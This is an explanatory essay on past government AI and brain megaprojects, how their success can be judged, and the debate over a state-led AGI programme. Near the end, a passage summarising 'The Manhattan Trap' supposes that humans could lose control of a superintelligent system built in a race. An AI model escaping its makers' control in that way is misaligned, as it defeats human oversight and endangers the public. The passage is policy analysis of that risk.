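# What government AI and brain megaprojects achieved, and what their record implies for national AI programmes

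## What a government megaproject is and how one can be judged

Since the early 1980s, governments have funded large programmes either to build computers that reason or to map or simulate the brain. Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, and the United States, Britain and the European Community followed with their own programmes within two years. A second wave, in neuroscience, began in 2013 with Europe's Human Brain Project and the US BRAIN Initiative. Programmes in Japan and China came later.

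Governments are again putting large sums into AI. US federal agencies have committed over $5 billion across 278 projects to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up research with AI (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Britain has set out its own package, partly for home-grown AI firms (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Some researchers and officials want to go further and copy the Manhattan Project, Apollo or CERN. So it matters what earlier programmes delivered for their money. People disagree about that, partly because they use the same words for different kinds of programme and measure success in different ways.

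### Three kinds of programme

A megaproject is a single named programme that lasts years, costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and has a public goal set in advance. Its headline goal is the result its sponsors promised when they funded it. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) uses a higher threshold of about a billion dollars, but that would exclude several of the computing programmes of the 1980s. The Fifth Generation project is a clear example of a megaproject, with one ministry, one technical framework and a fixed term.

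A crash programme is a megaproject that puts speed first and accepts waste, parallel attempts and often secrecy to achieve it. The Manhattan Project is the model, although its goal became public only afterwards. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that the project's cost rose from a guess of $400 million to about $2 billion while almost no one in Congress knew about it.

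In a distributed programme, a government funds many independent teams, chosen by competition, to work on a common theme. One example is ESPRIT, the European Community's information technology programme. The Commission issued open invitations to tender and normally paid half the cost, and each project needed at least two independent companies from two member states, according to *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, an entry in the EU's research database, CORDIS.

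Some programmes do not fit neatly into one class. The US Strategic Computing programme had one name and one manager, the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, but DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opened most of the hardware and software development to competition.

### The main cases

The table below gives nominal spending, not adjusted for inflation. The sums are not strictly comparable, since some are plans and others are totals.

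*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a figure of ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, which implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. At about 250 yen, near the rate when the project began, the sum would be roughly $217 million, so the dollar figure depends heavily on which year's exchange rate one uses.

DARPA expected Strategic Computing to cost about $600 million in its first five years, but had budgeted for only three of those years, at $50 million, $95 million and $150 million. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review for Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic put the cost of the full ten years at $1 billion.

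The figure for Alvey, the British programme, is also for planned spending. The industry secretary told Parliament that the research would cost about £350 million (Hansard, 1983). The state would pay £200 million, covering all of the £50 million of academic work and half of the £300 million of industrial work. *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) gives June 1988 as the programme's planned end.

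ESPRIT's first phase had a planned cost of 1.5 billion European units of account, split equally between the Commission and industry, according to *Commonplaces*, a news column of the time. Later phases ran to 1994, and the third alone had an estimated budget of ECU 1,338 million, according to CORDIS's *RTD programme in the field of information technologies (1990-1994)*.

| Programme | Sponsor | Years | Headline goal | Nominal public spending |
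|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | 1982–1992 | A parallel computer that draws inferences, built on logic programming (programs written as logical statements from which the computer derives answers) | ¥54.15 billion |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | 1983–1993 | A broad base of "machine intelligence" technology, shown in an autonomous vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval battle management system | About $1 billion |
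| Alvey | UK Departments of Industry and of Education and Science, Ministry of Defence | 1983–1988 | Key technologies that would let British firms compete in world markets | About £200 million (planned) |
| ESPRIT, first phase | European Commission | 1984–1988 | The basic technologies European industry would need to compete in the 1990s | About 750 million units of account (planned) |
| Human Brain Project | European Commission, with national partners | 2013–2023 | A computer simulation of the human brain | In its own section |
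| BRAIN Initiative | US federal agencies, chiefly the National Institutes of Health | From 2013 | Tools to record and map brain circuits at work | In the section on the US, Chinese and Japanese programmes |
| China Brain Project | China's Ministry of Science and Technology | From 2021 | An account of how the brain produces cognition, with uses in medicine and brain-inspired computing | In the same section |
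| Brain/MINDS | Japan's science ministry, later its medical research agency | From 2014 | A map of the marmoset brain, as a route to human brain disorders | In the same section |

### Four tests of success

The headline goal is the easiest thing to check. DARPA promised an autonomous vehicle, for example, and an observer can see whether the project produced one.

Spillovers are benefits outside a project's headline goal, such as trained people or tools and methods that others can use. They can make up most of the return. Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as a better model than the Manhattan Project because it left behind new tools and analytical methods, even though its goal by itself arguably had little tangible outcome.

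A programme's counterfactual value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the programme had not existed, or if its sponsor had spent the money another way.

The last test is the programme's effect on its field. A programme may leave the field with more people and better methods, or it may weaken the field if one approach took most of the money and then fell short of expectations.

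A project can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. The Channel Tunnel carries trains between Britain and France, as promised, and Flyvbjerg calls the service fast and convenient, but he also puts the total loss to the British economy at $17.8 billion. The Sydney Opera House went 1,400 percent over budget and became one of the best-known buildings in the world. Alexander Budzier, an Oxford researcher who works with Flyvbjerg, describes a business example in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). A German supermarket company spent half a billion euros on an accounting system, which went live on time and won industry awards. Fifteen months later a new chief executive wrote it off because it did not fit the business.

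The verdict on a research project often depends on the test chosen. Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the Fifth Generation for showing that logic could serve as one framework for designing both machines and software. That is a judgement about the field, and a sponsor who had hoped for commercial products might have cared little about it. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits the project with brain atlases, simulation platforms and a new culture of collaboration. These are also spillovers and effects on the field, and the Commission was assessing a project it had funded.

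The judgement also depends on when it is made. Alic thought it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, though he found few civilian spin-offs. He pointed out that new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field, and that DARPA's early computer network grew for three decades before the public noticed the Internet. He also said that no one can know what the programme would have achieved under its original plan.

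The judgement of a programme depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a government spends €1,000 million over ten years on a machine meant to interpret speech among twenty languages as well as a person can. The finished machine handles only six, so the programme misses its headline goal. But the methods, data and trained engineers it produces are worth €1,600 million to the economy. Companies and universities would have produced €400 million of that anyway, so the programme added €1,200 million, which is €200 million more than it cost. If ordinary research grants of the same total would have added €1,100 million, the programme was also a better use of the money, by €100 million.

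So the programme fails on its headline goal but passes against the counterfactual. The weak point is the €400 million, which nobody ever observes. If the figure were €500 million, the programme would do only as well as the grants. If it were above €600 million, the country would have done better not to spend the money.

### Forecasting from the record of similar projects

Those tests apply once a programme is over. A government deciding whether to start one needs a forecast, which planners usually make by listing the project's tasks, estimating each one and adding up the estimates. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster instead picks a class of completed, comparable projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that this moves the planners' best guess towards the average of the class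 and widens the range around it.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the reference class for roads held 172 completed projects, and a ministry willing to accept a 50 percent risk of an overrun had to add 15 percent to the estimate. A road estimated at £100 million would get a budget of £115 million, or more if the ministry wanted a lower risk of an overrun.

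Flyvbjerg, who has spent much of his career collecting such classes, found that nine out of ten megaprojects exceed their budgets and that this rate had not improved in 70 years of comparable data. Average overruns after inflation were 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads, figures that *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) repeats. Benefits fall short too, with demand for new rail lines averaging 51 percent below forecast. ENR's *Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'* reports a study of 2,062 public works in which projects that cost more than expected were, on average, also worth less than expected.

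Flyvbjerg also estimated that about one megaproject in a thousand meets its targets for cost, schedule and benefits together. He assumed a one-in-ten chance of meeting each target and multiplied the three. This is doubtful because it treats the targets as independent, when late projects also tend to go over budget. Direct counts are somewhat higher. In Budzier's database of more than 22,000 projects, 50 percent kept to budget, 8 percent kept to budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. The 50 percent is much higher than Flyvbjerg's one in ten, presumably because the database is not limited to megaprojects.

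Information technology projects have a different pattern, with many small overruns and a few enormous ones. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that the overruns of 5,392 IT projects followed a power law. The chance of an overrun larger than x is proportional to x^−α, so a low α means that extreme cases stay fairly common. With α at 1, doubling the size of the overrun only halves its probability. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 types of project and found that IT was the only one with α at or below 1. Such a distribution has no finite mean, so the average keeps climbing as more projects are added, and a planner cannot safely budget for it.

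### How far the figures apply to research

Only part of this applies to a programme like the Human Brain Project. Anyone can count the cars on a road and compare the total with the forecast, but a research programme seldom has a forecast of benefits precise enough to calculate a 51 percent error. A half-built bridge is useless, so the builders go back for more money, whereas a research agency can spend what it has and deliver less. DARPA's plan made funding for the later years depend on progress. A research programme can therefore stay within its budget and achieve nothing, and nobody could tell from its cost figures.

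The reference class is also a problem. Britain had 172 roads to learn from, while the table above has only eight rows, spread across two sciences and four decades. Choosing a class is partly an art even in construction, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), and the method can miss outcomes that have no precedent. That matters little for a road, but research programmes exist partly to produce such outcomes, and one of these may make up for many failures.

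The behaviour of planners does seem to carry over to research programmes. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) studied managers' tendency to see their own project as singular, and linked it to forecasting accuracy and performance. Budzier calls talk of a "unique" project the biggest single warning of a cost blowout, because people who believe it stop learning from history. The founders of a brain or AI programme are especially likely to believe their project is unique, sometimes with reason. Vague goals and one-off designs, two proposed explanations for the extreme overruns in IT, are also common in research. Where a programme mostly buys buildings and machines, the construction figures apply fairly directly. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, a scientific instrument, went 450 percent over budget, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

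Another hazard is capture, in which the people who control a programme's goals or money also gain from them. It is hard to detect from figures on cost and schedule. When the British government put a board of industrialists over the Alvey programme, the MP Bob Cryer raised the question of capture by asking whether the board's members would have financial interests in the industry.

Safety culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether people report hazards and whether work stops when they do. Written rules are not enough to create it, since an engineer required to report a fault may still keep quiet if colleagues who spoke up lost their jobs.

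### Which programmes people remember

People who argue from past programmes tend to start with the famous ones, which are not a fair sample. Wellerstein found that almost every week someone called for a new Manhattan Project, for cancer, solar power or nutritional supplements. People invoke the US "War on Cancer" less often, although it added a great deal of knowledge and many cancers are now treatable. They remember spectacular successes and failures, but overlook programmes that did moderately well or quietly faded.

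Scholars have made this mistake too. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that ignorance helps big projects because planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve them, so useful things get built that an accurate forecast would have stopped. Flyvbjerg objects that Hirschman studied only 11 projects and admitted to a colleague that he had deliberately stressed unexpected successes. John Sawyer, whose work inspired Hirschman, had left out the failures. Large databases reduce the problem but don't remove it. The sample of 5,392 IT projects, for instance, includes only completed ones, so it omits abandoned projects, some of which were probably among the worst.

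The eight programmes in the table were also selected in this way, since each was prominent enough for people to write about. Their success rate is therefore little evidence of the odds for the next one. They are better evidence of how programmes go right or wrong, including who set the goal, what happened when the technology changed, and who could stop the work. Alvey and ESPRIT are seldom cited as models or warnings, but for this purpose they deserve as much attention as the Fifth Generation.

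## The case for a state-led AI programme, national or shared

People who want governments to build advanced AI mostly point to the Manhattan Project, Apollo and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They disagree about which to copy and whether one country or several should be in charge, but most share four premises: advanced AI will decide which states are powerful; private companies do too little about security and safety; only a state can supply the secrecy, energy and legal authority the work needs; and governments have succeeded before at concentrating people and money on a hard technical problem.

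Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published online in June 2024. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this as a forecast and leaves open whether the project will be any good, but much of the essay argues that nothing else would work.

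### The four premises

Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within a few years, because AI systems would take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. A lead of a few months might then decide a war, and he thinks the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He therefore groups AGI with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet, though he accepts that it will have civilian uses. This premise depends on rapid progress, because being first matters much less if new abilities arrive gradually and rivals can copy them within months.

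Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could protect its AI models from a foreign intelligence service that had made stealing them its top priority. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model, so a single theft could wipe out a lead that cost billions to build. To prevent this, he wants extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside secure government rooms and physical protection for the data centres.

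*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI laboratory. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since companies that lose secrets seldom announce it. Even if the claim is true, it supports state protection of laboratories more directly than state control of them. A government could vet staff and guard buildings at a private company, as it already does with defence contractors.

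The safety argument is that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. Suppose three American companies are within a month of one another, and all are nine months ahead of China. One of them sees warning signs and wants to delay its next training run by three months. If it waits alone, the other two pass it and somebody builds the risky model anyway. A single merged project could wait three months and still be six months ahead of China.

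This works only if the lead is large and someone can measure it. With a two-month lead, the merged project would be in the same position as the lone company, with China in place of the domestic competitors. Aschenbrenner's own example is close to that case, with officials wondering whether to postpone a run just as they hear that China has stolen the weights. He is not confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks startups would do worse.

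He also thinks that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. Democracies control their armed forces through laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders. Nobody proposes to make nuclear weapons safer by giving many companies their own arsenals. He notes that the special governance structures AI companies have tried collapsed at the first test, probably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023. He would not copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy towards Congress, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the AI project's key officials.

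*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes more detailed checks. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. A risk monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Another body would follow foreign projects and plan for emergencies, including the discovery of an unacceptable risk. The proposal assumes that the board could stop the work against the wishes of officials who believe they are in a race.

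The last premise, that concentrated effort has worked before, rests mainly on the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, which are famous successes and not a fair sample. Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project partly as a warning about slow starts. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and a US committee at first ignored a British report from March 1941 that concluded a bomb was inevitable. The full effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner saw the same pattern in the Covid pandemic, when Congress did little for weeks and then approved spending of more than a tenth of national income. He argues that if a government project is coming anyway, starting early would leave time to secure the laboratories and choose competent people.

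His project need not involve nationalisation. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. The government's relationship with them would resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, companies would be free to sell civilian products, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

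So far little of this has happened. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the essays with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on course, but the political ones had mostly failed. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the United States had loosened its export controls. The forecast runs to 2028, so this result is provisional, but it counts against Aschenbrenner's claim that governments would see the need once the technology advanced. The largest federal effort, the Genesis Mission, leaves the race to AGI to companies.

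### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commission members voted for the report. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China.

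The commissioners proposed giving the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also proposed that the defence secretary give items the AI industry needs a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US government's system for urgent defence purchases. Suppliers must fill DX orders before their other orders, so the project could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of other customers.

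The recommendation includes no budget, deadline or lead agency. It does not specify whether there would be one laboratory or several, who would own the resulting system, how much of the work would be secret or what safety conditions would apply. The goal is also unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an ordinary professional in every field might meet the first part of that definition but would fail the second, so the definition does not settle when the programme would have reached its goal.

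Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that Apollo and the Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry. That is largely true, but in both cases the government specified what it wanted and owned the main result. Companies building AGI would already have their own products and customers.

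Axios also asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had AGI than China's, and that there were risks to confront along the way. He focused on who should have AGI and said little about whether anyone could control it. Randall Schriver, the other commissioner in the interview, worried more about American complacency while China surged ahead.

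The commissioners' urgency came from their view that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Kuiken told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on intelligence agencies for a warning. A government that reasons this way will always find grounds to hurry, because a lack of evidence that China is ahead does not reassure it.

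### Apollo and the Army as models

Some supporters of a large national programme think it should be modelled on Apollo, not the Manhattan Project. They include Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), their article for the website Lawfare, puts the annual cost of each programme at about 0.4 percent of US national income, or some $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one device, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses.

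They compare AGI to a general-purpose technology, valuable in many fields, and reject the idea that it is a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. On this view, the country that applies AI most widely will gain the most. Wide use depends on public trust, which secrecy would damage. They cite American nuclear power as a warning. By their count it killed 11 people in 70 years, but it lost public support, partly because people associated it with the bomb.

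They also doubt that the United States would win a contest of scale. Training the largest models takes enormous amounts of electricity, and China plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. Export controls on chips help, but China can use older chips in larger numbers.

Chessen and Martell list seven aims for an Apollo-style programme:

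- spread AI through the economy, for instance with advice services for small firms like those that agricultural agencies run for farmers;
- build useful civilian applications in education, health care, government and cyber defence;
- fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case the current one stalls or China finds a better one;
- pay for research on safety and security;
- collect data on how experts solve real problems and how machines act in the physical world;
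- expand energy production, especially nuclear;
- conduct diplomacy with China so that the effort does not start a militarised race.

This is a sensible list, but it doesn't much resemble Apollo, which had a single goal that the public could see had been met. Most of the seven aims would suit a distributed programme better. The Moon landing is therefore weak evidence for them, because it showed that a government could succeed by concentrating on one target. Apollo was also part of a race with the Soviet Union, although a civilian agency ran it in public.

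The US Army has a different claim to a role, based on its record of building and securing research sites. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington think tank that published the paper, point out that scientists designed the atomic bomb but the Army built the towns, power supplies and roads they depended on. It built communities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years, and its counterintelligence officers cleared the workers and watched the sites.

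Kwon and Jensen think AI now needs the same kind of support. They believe the basic mathematics and designs are already known and progress comes from data, refinement and access to chips, so the work involves a large network of companies more than a hidden laboratory. Army Reserve and National Guard units could help build data centres and power plants in short surges. Teams of counterintelligence agents, signals analysts and cyber specialists could help companies defend themselves. The Army could also provide land on its bases and train soldiers to use AI and to do the welding and wiring that data centres need.

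This is the least demanding of the American proposals, because it leaves research to the companies and gives the state jobs it has done before. Kwon, who wrote it with Jensen, is the Army's director of strategic operations, and the Army would benefit from the plan. They call the task a "quintessentially Army problem". Their proposal would do nothing about the competition between companies that worries Aschenbrenner, and if its claim about known methods is wrong, the country could end up with many data centres built for the wrong kind of AI.

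### CERN and the shared version

Smaller countries have another reason to want a public programme, since none of them can match American or Chinese spending on its own. Supporters of a joint effort often call it a "CERN for AI". Jörg Bienert, who led the German AI Association, used the phrase in 2021 when he warned that Europe was becoming dependent on American models, according to The Decoder.

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and it now has about two dozen members. Each member has one vote on its governing Council and may send two delegates, usually an official and a scientist. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing the director-general, who runs the laboratory, requires two thirds of all members. Members pay in proportion to national income. Germany contributes about a fifth of the annual budget of somewhat over a billion Swiss francs, but still has only one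 vote. Universities and institutes from many countries propose the experiments, build the detectors and pay for much of them. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Some of what makes CERN work is missing in AI. A large collider is a single machine that no member would build alone and that is useless until it is complete. Computing power is easy to divide, and only the biggest training runs need tens of thousands of chips working together. AI companies also build rival systems and offer researchers several times what a public laboratory pays, while CERN faces no such competition. CERN loses little by publishing, because a measurement of the Higgs boson has no obvious military or commercial value, but an open AI laboratory would give its results to China and to American companies along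 with everyone else.

European politicians have used the comparison with CERN loosely. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, partly for very large data centres called gigafactories. European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI* quotes her calling it "akin to a CERN for AI", open to all scientists and companies, not just the biggest. The EU was not going to pay most of the money itself. Communications of the ACM reported that much of it would have to come from private sources, and that a business group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, had pledged €150 billion.

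By July 2026 the EU had a more definite plan for gigafactories. It was offering €10 billion for seven sites, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The plan keeps CERN's shared equipment but drops the single laboratory with its own staff and research programme, and it relies on investors for two thirds of the money.

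The Commission also has a looser scheme, RAISE, through which companies and foundations pledge resources for scientists. It gives researchers better tools without creating a new institution. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to sign up, and participants can contribute models, computing capacity, data or training.

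A joint project to build AGI would probably be even less like CERN. Aschenbrenner imagines an inner group of democracies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb. Its members would share talent and chips and check one another. Other countries, including some that are not democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules, an arrangement he takes from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The plan keeps CERN's pooling of resources but drops its open publication and its ban on military work. The members would hardly be equals, since the United States would lead.

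### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest thing so far to a CERN for AI. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes a non-profit research laboratory committed to open science. The founders argue that some research is too long-term for venture capital and takes too much computing power and engineering for a university. This argument for state involvement is more modest than one based on national survival, and easier to defend.

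EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion. Private founders, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of computing a year on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. This is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs in constant use, roughly a ninth of the number in one planned gigafactory. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, the computing would be worth €200 million a year, compared with €160 million a year in private cash.

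These resources would let a laboratory test new ideas on a serious scale, but not keep up with the leading companies if Chessen and Martell are right that a single frontier model could cost $100 billion to train by 2027. EFAI's purpose therefore matters, and descriptions of it differ. The founders talk of going "beyond large language models", the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, and of producing a new generation of startups. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, with an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory could find a successor to current methods on this budget if it had the right idea, but it would need far more money to replace American models.

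Control of EFAI is only partly settled. The countries intend to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for joint projects by at least three member states. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. In such a consortium, an assembly of members adopts the budget and appoints a director. Companies may join, but the states must together hold most of the votes, however much money the companies contribute. The Commission has no vote, but it can veto decisions about work funded by EU programmes it manages.

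That would give governments firmer control than the sources of cash might suggest. But it applies only to the consortium, and a separate non-profit company set up to receive the private money could have quite different rules. EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). As of early December 2026, the consortium still needed approval, and the countries were still only planning to give the computing time. AMD sells the kind of chip the laboratory will need, so its position also deserves some attention.

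Not everyone who worries about Europe's dependence wants a European frontier laboratory. A group of experts wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) in a personal capacity between May and September, before EFAI's launch. They accept much of the first premise, since they regard guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial for a country to thrive. They consider two ways of getting it, a European frontier project or secure access to foreign models, and concentrate on the second because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

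EFAI is cheap enough to avoid that objection, but its small budget means it probably cannot provide what these experts think Europe needs, unless its researchers find a much less expensive way to reach the frontier. Depending on access to foreign models is also risky, because a guarantee of access is only as reliable as the government or company that gives it. McNeil reported that European leaders already worry that other countries could use their technology as a weapon against Europe.

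### What would have to be true

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a state or a company should hold great power. The rest is about facts, and here the earlier programmes offer some evidence. Depending on the version, the case needs most of these claims to hold:

- A government can pick a goal, and often a technical route, that will still make sense when the programme ends. A ten-year plan for today's kind of AI would be a poor investment if another kind overtook it.
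- Money, chips and organisation are the main things lacking. If progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, a bigger budget may only buy more of what already exists.
- A national programme would leave its country further ahead. It would gain little if rivals answered with programmes of their own.
- Public officials can keep control of the goals and the money, even when they depend on the companies and scientists who gain from both.
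- Concentrating resources on one project achieves more than spreading them over many teams.
- The Manhattan Project, Apollo and CERN succeeded for reasons that also apply to AI.
- A state project in a hurry, and perhaps in secret, would take warnings more seriously than a company does. Aschenbrenner needs this more than anyone, and he is unsure of it.
- Governments can still add something important in a field where private companies have most of the researchers and the best models. Guards, power stations and legal authority are plausible candidates, but they could go to the existing companies without a new public laboratory.

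## The case against a central programme

Opponents of a central AI programme make at least three arguments, often in the same article. Some think AI is too unlike the atomic bomb for the Manhattan Project to be a useful guide. Others accept much of the comparison and conclude that a race to build superintelligence would endanger the country that started it. Some support government spending on AI but would rather it went to shared equipment, training and basic research.

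Accepting one of these arguments may mean giving up part of another. If AI will never be a decisive weapon, for instance, rivals have little reason to attack data centres to stop a country from building it.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

People have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that the nuclear comparison appears to have become the dominant one. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

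A government programme to build AGI would have no clear test of success. The atomic bomb programme had one, because everyone present in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 could tell whether the device had exploded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that many experts expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here. It adds that measurements of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, and that nobody can count AI as one counts planes or missiles. A government pursuing AGI could therefore declare victory early, or keep paying long after it had what it needed.

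The bomb was also a single product with a single customer, whereas an AI model has thousands of uses. Much of the danger begins when its maker releases it to the public, because other people can then use it to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Gibbons compares the heads of the leading companies, who decide on such releases, with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She finds the nuclear analogy helpful on this one point because it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. That danger could remain under a state programme, which would take the decision away from company heads but might still leave it with very few people.

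The US government had no private rivals when it built the atomic bomb, but companies own today's best AI models. Kuiken points out that the Manhattan Project also relied on contractors, and its budget partly supports this. According to Wellerstein, about 80 percent of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the scientific centre. AI also needs huge industrial plants, but the wartime engineers knew which materials their plants had to produce. Nobody knows how much computing AGI will need, or whether computing is enough.

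Moreover, the factories came at the end of a long scientific effort. Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, argue that the bomb grew out of decades of basic research, open exchange between scientists and an American culture that attracted refugees from fascism. On this account, a government that copies only the three years of construction would miss the conditions that made the bomb possible.

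Wellerstein's main objection is to the secrecy. The Manhattan Project began because American officials feared a German bomb, although Germany never committed the resources to build one. They first thought of their own bomb as a deterrent, but most of those involved came to assume that the United States would use it, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people handled questions of wartime policy. The secrecy shut out Congress and the public but not Stalin, whose spies got deep into the project.

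He does allow that a government might want another Manhattan Project if it faced a threat as great as a Nazi bomb. Aschenbrenner thinks AI is such a threat. The analogy's flaws therefore count heavily against people who use "Manhattan Project" to mean a large budget, but much less against Aschenbrenner.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that lead people like Aschenbrenner to think a race is necessary would, if true, also make it self-defeating.

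One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require very sudden progress, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not defenceless. The other assumption is that governments are well informed, reasonably rational and concerned above all with their own survival. A government that did not understand the stakes would have no reason to race.

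Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions:

- **War.** If China believes that an American project will end its nuclear deterrent, it has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps by cyberattack or a limited strike. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. In the first case there is no race to justify the project. Secrecy is unlikely at the necessary scale. And if China thinks it can win, the race is so close that the United States has no spare time for safety.
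- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. The sudden progress that the argument requires would also leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would draw money and staff away from that work.
- **Concentrated power at home.** Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. A coup would become much easier. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that it was meant to protect.

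The United States gains little from racing if China can steal the project's results by spying, but preventing that theft gives China a stronger motive to attack.

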